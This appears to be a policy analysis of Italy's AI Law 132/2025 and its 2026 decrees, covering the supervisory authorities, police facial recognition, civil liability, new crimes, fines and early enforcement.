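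Medical researchers gain more from the law than most people do. Article 8 lets public bodies, non-profits and research hospitals reuse patient data to develop AI without asking for consent again, once they have removed direct identifiers. Private health companies can do the same in joint projects with these organisations. Researchers must still inform patients, though a general notice on a website is enough. They must also notify the Garante, which has 30 days to block the project.

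Article 4(4) requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. Italy had already set 14 as the age at which children can consent to online services using their data, but the new rule also covers access to AI itself. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their data if the information they are given is easy to find and understand. The law does not specify how providers should check a child's age.

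On copyright, Article 25 protects works made with AI's help if they result from the author's own intellectual work. A picture that a model generates from a short prompt would probably fail this test, while a novel that the author planned, rewrote and edited with a model's help should pass. The article also lets AI developers copy text and data from works they can lawfully access, within the existing copyright exceptions. Outside scientific research, those exceptions let rights holders opt out.

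Article 26 contains the new crimes and heavier penalties. The best known is Article 612-quater of the penal code, on deepfakes, which carries one to five years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that someone spread images, video or voices falsified or altered by AI, without the consent of the person concerned, and caused that person unjust harm. The material must also be able to pass as genuine, so an obvious parody should fall outside the crime. Victims normally have to file a complaint, but prosecutors can act without one in some cases, for example if the victim is incapacitated by age or illness.

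The same article raises the prison term for offenders who use AI to two to six years for deceiving voters and two to seven years for market manipulation. It also makes the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for crimes in general if the AI served as an insidious means, hindered the victim's or the state's defence, or made the consequences worse.

### Article 19 and the next strategy

Article 19 of the law requires an interministerial committee to approve a national AI strategy at least every two years. Previously, a government could let the old strategy lapse without writing a new one. Before each approval, the Department for Digital Transformation must reach agreement with AgID and ACN and consult the enterprise, university and defence ministers. The Department must also send its monitoring results to parliament every year.

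The annual results may be more useful than the new deadline, because members of parliament could use them to question ministers about individual promises. But the law sets no date for the first results, provides no money for the strategy and attaches no consequence to missing a deadline. It also does not specify when the two years begin. They ended in July 2026 if counted from the publication of the 2024 strategy, or end in October 2027 if counted from the law's entry into force.

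No successor seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Butti wrote to Meloni about the update in February, and the committee that started work in June is preparing a strategy for 2026–2028, with Greco again as coordinator. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri specified that the committee must finish by 31 January 2027, though Butti can reactivate it after that. Its members are unpaid. They can hear from companies, researchers and unions, but official secrecy covers their work, so the public may learn little about the new plan until it is finished, well into the period it covers.

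### The €1 billion

Article 23 authorises investments of up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. The money comes from the Venture Capital Support Fund, created by a 2018 law. The enterprise ministry is the investor, and CDP Venture Capital, an asset manager controlled by the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, chooses and manages the investments.

Under this article, the state invests in companies rather than giving them grants. It buys shares ("equity") or provides financing that partly resembles shares, such as a loan that can convert into them ("quasi-equity"). It can invest through new venture capital funds or alongside existing ones. The money can go to innovative small firms at any stage from first experiments to expansion, or to larger companies that could become "national technology champions". All must have an operating base in Italy.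 The Department and ACN have seats on the funds' governing bodies.

The €1 billion is therefore a cap on how much existing money can be used, and the law reserves none of it for AI. Quantum computing, telecommunications and "Web 3" companies can compete for the same money. In March 2024, Meloni had already announced a €1 billion AI fund run by CDP. Neither the ministry nor CDP Venture Capital appears to have published the total invested in companies under Article 23.

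Even if the full billion were spent, it would mainly help companies that build AI, while most Italian firms need help using it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Bank of Italy survey* criticised the bill, then still in parliament, for lacking immediate support for businesses. *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a paper in the Bank of Italy's occasional series, favours a coherent strategy over loosely targeted subsidies. It recommends guiding firms through adoption, supporting specialised suppliers, and investing in legal certainty, data sharing and access to computing power. Article 23 fits the recommendation on suppliers. Butti told Astorri that the government was also considering a guarantee fund, which could make it easier for companies to borrow.

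### Was Italy first in Europe?

Italy was the first EU country to pass a broad national AI law, which combines a strategy, supervisors, rules for particular sectors and new crimes. Denmark's parliament had already legislated for the AI Act in May 2025, four months before the Italian Senate's final vote, and its law named the Danish authorities in time for the August deadline that Italy missed. Spain had founded an AI supervisory agency in 2023.

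Whether the EU regulation needed such a broad national law beside it matters more than whether Italy's was first. Some national legislation was unavoidable, because each country has to name its own authorities and set up a system of penalties. The AI Act also leaves gaps that Italy had good reason to fill. It requires deepfakes to be labelled but sets no prison sentence for using one to ruin a person's reputation, and it does not settle who owns a song written with a model's help.

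The case against the law starts with the government's own strategy, whose experts listed "national over-regulation" among the main risks and advised against adding further rules on top of the AI Act. They preferred guidelines that firms and citizens could easily follow. Much of Law 132/2025 consists of general principles, such as transparency and human oversight, that repeat European law without making it clearer. Other parts depended on later decrees, so companies had to wait to learn what the law would mean in practice. Article 16, for example, gave the government twelve months to write rules on the data and algorithms used to train AI, but neither of the 2026 decrees is based on it.

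The criticism is strongest for the general principles and Article 13, and weakest for the deepfake crime and the rules on medical data, which do things the AI Act does not. The law took effect only in October 2025, so it would be unfair to blame it for the 47.3% of hesitant firms that cited unclear regulation that year. Istat's next surveys will be a better test of whether the law has made the rules clearer to such firms.

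## Choosing and empowering the authorities: AgID and ACN

In Article 20 of Law 132/2025, parliament chose AgID and ACN as supervisors instead of the Garante, which had asked for the role.

### The dispute over independence

In March 2024, a month before the cabinet approved the bill, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, had written to parliament and the government to propose the Garante as the AI authority. He argued that AI affects fundamental rights, so its supervisor should be independent of the government. He also pointed out that AI and data protection overlap heavily, and that a single authority could apply both sets of rules consistently.

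The strongest arguments for choosing AgID and ACN are that both already existed, which mattered for a law with almost no funding, and that ACN's staff know how to look for flaws in software. Article 20 also suggests an industrial motive, since it makes AgID responsible for promoting AI and ACN for promoting it in cybersecurity. Combining promotion with supervision suits a government that wants more AI in the economy, but it gives the agencies a reason to go easy on the companies they supervise.

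The AI Act allows government agencies to serve as national authorities. Article 70 requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", which an agency can do in principle. Article 74(8) is stricter for high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, where the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence.

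The European Commission raised this point in its detailed opinion C(2024) 7814 of 5 November 2024, reminding Italy of the level of independence required in these sensitive areas. A detailed opinion is a formal objection to a draft national law, and the government that receives one must tell the Commission how it intends to respond.

Parliament kept both AgID and ACN. The final text of Article 20 leaves intact the powers of the Garante and of AGCOM, the communications regulator, as a speaker explained in debate (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). But Italy did not list the Garante among the AI Act's market surveillance authorities until Decree 179/2026, almost two years after the Commission's opinion. The decree met the Commission's objection, but Italy never accepted the Garante's broader claim.

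The problem of independence remains for everything that ACN supervises. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the agency's director general. Under the draft decree, ACN proposes the regulation on how it carries out inspections, but the prime minister issues it, while the financial supervisors write their own rules. This could become awkward if ACN has to inspect an AI system that a ministry uses.

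### From drafts to decrees

The draft on the authorities reached parliament on 3 July 2026, more than three weeks after the cabinet's preliminary approval. In a covering letter, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 421* (2026), the minister for relations with parliament, Luca Ciriani, asked the committees to start at once. He did not yet have the opinions of the Unified Conference or the Garante, or those of AgID and ACN, so the committees began examining the two agencies' powers without a formal opinion from either.

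The Garante adopted its opinion on 14 July and publicised it on 29 July, six days before the cabinet's final vote. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) was favourable, but with four conditions:

- The Garante should be able to issue guidelines in its own area, as the draft allowed AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors to do.
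- Its fines should follow the procedure in the privacy code, including the rules on who keeps the money.
- The decree should settle who is liable when the Garante itself assesses whether a system complies with the AI Act.
- The Garante should take part in any sandbox project that uses personal data.

The draft barred employers from leaving decisions such as hiring or dismissal entirely to an automated system. The Garante also suggested extending this ban to evaluations of workers. Otherwise, an employer might let software rate its staff and have a manager make only the final decision, based on the rating.

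According to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), the final decree has 54 articles, three more than the draft. It is unclear whether the additions meet the Garante's conditions. The condition on sandboxes matters least, because Article 57(10) of the AI Act already requires data protection authorities to be involved and applies directly in Italy.

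### Who supervises what

As Studio Cataldi describes it, the decree keeps the draft's basic division of work. AgID is the notifying authority, and ACN is the general market surveillance authority and EU contact point. The Bank of Italy, CONSOB (the securities regulator) and IVASS (the insurance regulator) cover high-risk AI in their own financial fields, and the Garante covers the sensitive areas in Article 74(8).

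The financial supervisors oversee only two of the high-risk uses on the AI Act's current list, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The government's report on the draft assigns the first to the Bank of Italy and the second to IVASS, which seems to leave CONSOB with nothing to supervise until the EU extends the list. ACN still supervises banks' customer-service chatbots, which are not high-risk.

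Under the draft, ACN inspects regulated products that contain AI, such as machines and medical devices, jointly with the authority that already checks that type of product. If the authorities disagree about which of them has jurisdiction, the enterprise ministry convenes a meeting to resolve it. A coordination committee at the Presidency of the Council can give all these bodies common guidance on how to cooperate.

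### Inspections

Under the draft, ACN can open a case on its own initiative or after a report of a serious incident, a complaint that is not plainly unfounded, or a tip from another authority. It can demand information from providers and inspect them remotely or on site, without warning if necessary. The Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, can help.

Any person or company with reason to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain. The draft also lets the existing banking ombudsman hear bank customers' disputes over high-risk systems such as credit scoring. This may be more useful to customers than complaining to a supervisor, since it provides a procedure for individual disputes.

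AgID does not inspect AI systems. It audits the organisations that certify them, and can limit, suspend or withdraw their approval.

### Sandboxes, training and money

AgID and ACN run the new Italian sandbox together, giving priority to small firms and start-ups. A working group with equal numbers from each agency selects the projects and monitors the tests. Banks can use either this sandbox or an older one for financial technology. The draft decree left the rules on admission and operation to later joint decrees by the two agencies' directors general, so firms could not apply as soon as it took effect.

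The training rules mostly concern schools. Schools can teach AI as part of civic education, and teachers learn how to assess digital information critically and protect privacy. The €100 million for teacher training contrasts with the lack of funding for the supervisors. The Governo italiano's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), written for an earlier draft, said that the decree would create no new or greater costs for the public finances. The same limit applied to the final decree, because Article 24 of Law 132/2025 bars decrees issued under it from creating new costs. The money for teacher training therefore presumably comes from existing funds.

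In its report on the later draft, the government acknowledged AgID's "persistent" staff shortages and proposed to address them by letting the agency keep the fines it imposes. ACN also keeps its fines, mainly to pay for supervision. This is a weak way to fund a new regulator, because AgID's fines concern the work of certification bodies, of which there will be few, and most of the duties that ACN will enforce do not apply until December 2027. It also gives the agencies a financial reason to impose fines. The Garante called its own current funding insufficient and asked for a general review of it.

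### Facial recognition by the police

The AI Act bans the police from identifying people in real time in public places by their faces or other biometric data, with a few exceptions that each country can choose to allow. Italy allowed them in Decree 160/2026 and split them between two procedures. The details here come from the draft decree and the government's report on it, in the Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026).

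Under the first procedure, the police can search for specific people to stop a terrorist attack or another serious threat to life or safety, or to find missing persons and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A prosecutor must authorise the search, for up to 15 days at a time. In an emergency, the police can tell the prosecutor orally and start immediately, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide. If the prosecutor refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

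The second is for criminal investigations, for example to find a suspect or a fugitive. Here the prosecutor has to ask a judge. The crime must be on the AI Act's list of serious offences and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The government's reasoning makes this difference hard to justify. Its report called approval by a judge, rather than a prosecutor, the "essential" safeguard for investigations because the technology is so intrusive. But it is equally intrusive when the police use it for prevention. Relying on prosecutors may also breach the AI Act, which requires approval from a judicial authority or an independent administrative one. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, but in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about phone data, that a prosecutor who directs investigations is not independent enough to authorise police access. The government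 could answer that Italian prosecutors already authorise preventive phone tapping. The draft also borrows a limit from those rules, allowing prosecutors to use the results as leads but not as evidence at trial.

Facial recognition after a crime has caused a separate dispute. At places and events with particular security needs, such as stadiums, the draft allows cameras to store the biometric data of everyone who enters, together with their names and, where relevant, their seat numbers. The system deletes the data after seven days. If someone commits a crime before then, an officer can compare the suspect's image with the stored faces.

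Domani's *L'Ia all'italiana* reports that criminal lawyers object to this as preventive biometric identification of a whole crowd instead of a targeted search for a suspect. The government answers in its report that the police can use the system only after a crime, and only to identify people whom video and other objective evidence already implicate. The draft also bans general, untargeted identification and forbids the police from acting against anyone on the basis of a match alone.

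Both sides have a point, because the lawyers are describing how the system collects data and the government is describing how the data are used. In a stadium with 50,000 spectators, the police would hold biometric data on all 50,000 to identify perhaps a handful. The seven-day limit reduces the risk of abuse, but the collection is still untargeted.

### Civil liability and the new crime

The same draft decree would make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Normally, a claimant has to prove that the defendant's breach caused the damage, which is difficult if only the defendant can see how the system works. Under Article 18 of the draft, if the claimant proves the damage and a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise. The claimant must still prove any fault.

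Suppose a company uses hiring software without the human oversight that the AI Act requires, and the software rejects a qualified applicant. If she proves the missing oversight and her loss, the court presumes that one caused the other unless the company shows that she would have been rejected anyway. But this presumption applies only to breaches of the AI Act, and the oversight duty does not take effect until December 2027. Until then, the rule will mostly help people harmed by banned practices or breaches of the transparency rules.

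Claimants can also ask a judge to order the release of evidence, such as a system's logs and technical documentation. If the defendant refuses, the judge can treat the claimant's version of the facts as admitted, after weighing the other evidence. A certificate of compliance with the AI Act does not rule out liability. The other decree partly works against the disclosure of evidence by extending trade-secret protection to the data, algorithms and procedures used to train AI, so judges will have to decide how much a company must reveal.

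One objection is that Italian companies now face a presumption that competitors elsewhere may not. The European Commission proposed common EU rules on AI liability in 2022, but announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw them to simplify digital regulation. The Italian government justified the presumption on the grounds that AI systems are opaque and the two sides have unequal information. That is a good reason, and the presumption is limited enough that a careful company should be able to cope with it. A more practical weakness is that, as NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* pointed out, the draft did not require anyone to buy insurance, although victims can claim directly from the insurer of whoever caused the harm.

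The new Article 437-bis of the penal code punishes anyone who creates a real danger by failing to take the required safety or oversight measures for a high-risk system. The draft set two to eight years in prison for endangering public safety or state security, and one to five for endangering an individual. According to NT+ Diritto's summary, the final version applies the higher range only to state security, so endangering the public now carries one to five years. Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten if it endangers state security.

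Companies can also be liable, both for this crime and for deepfakes, according to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*. For the safety crime, the draft set a penalty of 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A judge values each quota at roughly €258 to €1,549 depending on the company's means, so the total is between about €155,000 and €1.55 million.

### Three systems and their supervisors

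Three common uses of AI show how the rules fit together. All three are high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act.

| System | Supervisor | High-risk duties for new systems | Systems already in use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit scoring | Bank of Italy | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| A company's hiring software | ACN | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
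| Police facial recognition | Garante | 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2030 |

The bank may have more than one supervisor. The draft gives the Bank of Italy powers only over financial institutions, so if the bank bought its scoring model from a software company, ACN would presumably supervise the seller. The Garante can also act if the bank or the seller misuses personal data.

The Italian rules on automated decisions at work took effect with Decree 179, so they already apply to the hiring software. Under the draft, a person with real authority must make the final decision, and workers have a right to an understandable explanation that includes AI's role.

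The ban on real-time identification by the police has applied since February 2025, and the Italian exceptions to it since 30 September 2026. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. After using it, they must notify the Garante and keep the logs for five years. A prosecutor or judge can delay the notice by three months, and then by three more.

### The maximum fines

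The AI Act sets maximum fines, and the Italian draft sets graduated fines within those limits. For a prohibited practice such as social scoring, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

For a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €140 million, because 7% of turnover is more than €35 million. This assumes that the whole group's turnover counts. The draft refers to the latest approved accounts of whoever is responsible, so a subsidiary may be able to argue for a lower figure.

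For a small firm with an annual turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine is €1.4 million, because 7% of its turnover is less than €35 million. Without the special rule for small firms, the maximum fine would be €35 million, which is more than the firm's annual turnover.

For minor breaches, the draft lets supervisors order a company to stop instead of fining it straight away. If the company has already stopped, they can publish a statement naming it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to a third more than it would have been for the original breach, but not above the ceiling.

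### Enforcement so far

A fine from ACN would be surprising this early, because it has had these powers for only six weeks and the draft made their use depend on further rules about inspections and complaints. The Garante brought the best-known Italian cases against AI companies, under privacy law. It acted against ChatGPT in 2023, and in January 2025 it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. A few months later it fined the American maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million.

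In October 2025 the Garante also acted against Clothoff, an app that generated fake nude images of real people. ACN can now pursue such an app under the AI Act's new ban, while the Garante pursues it for misusing personal data.
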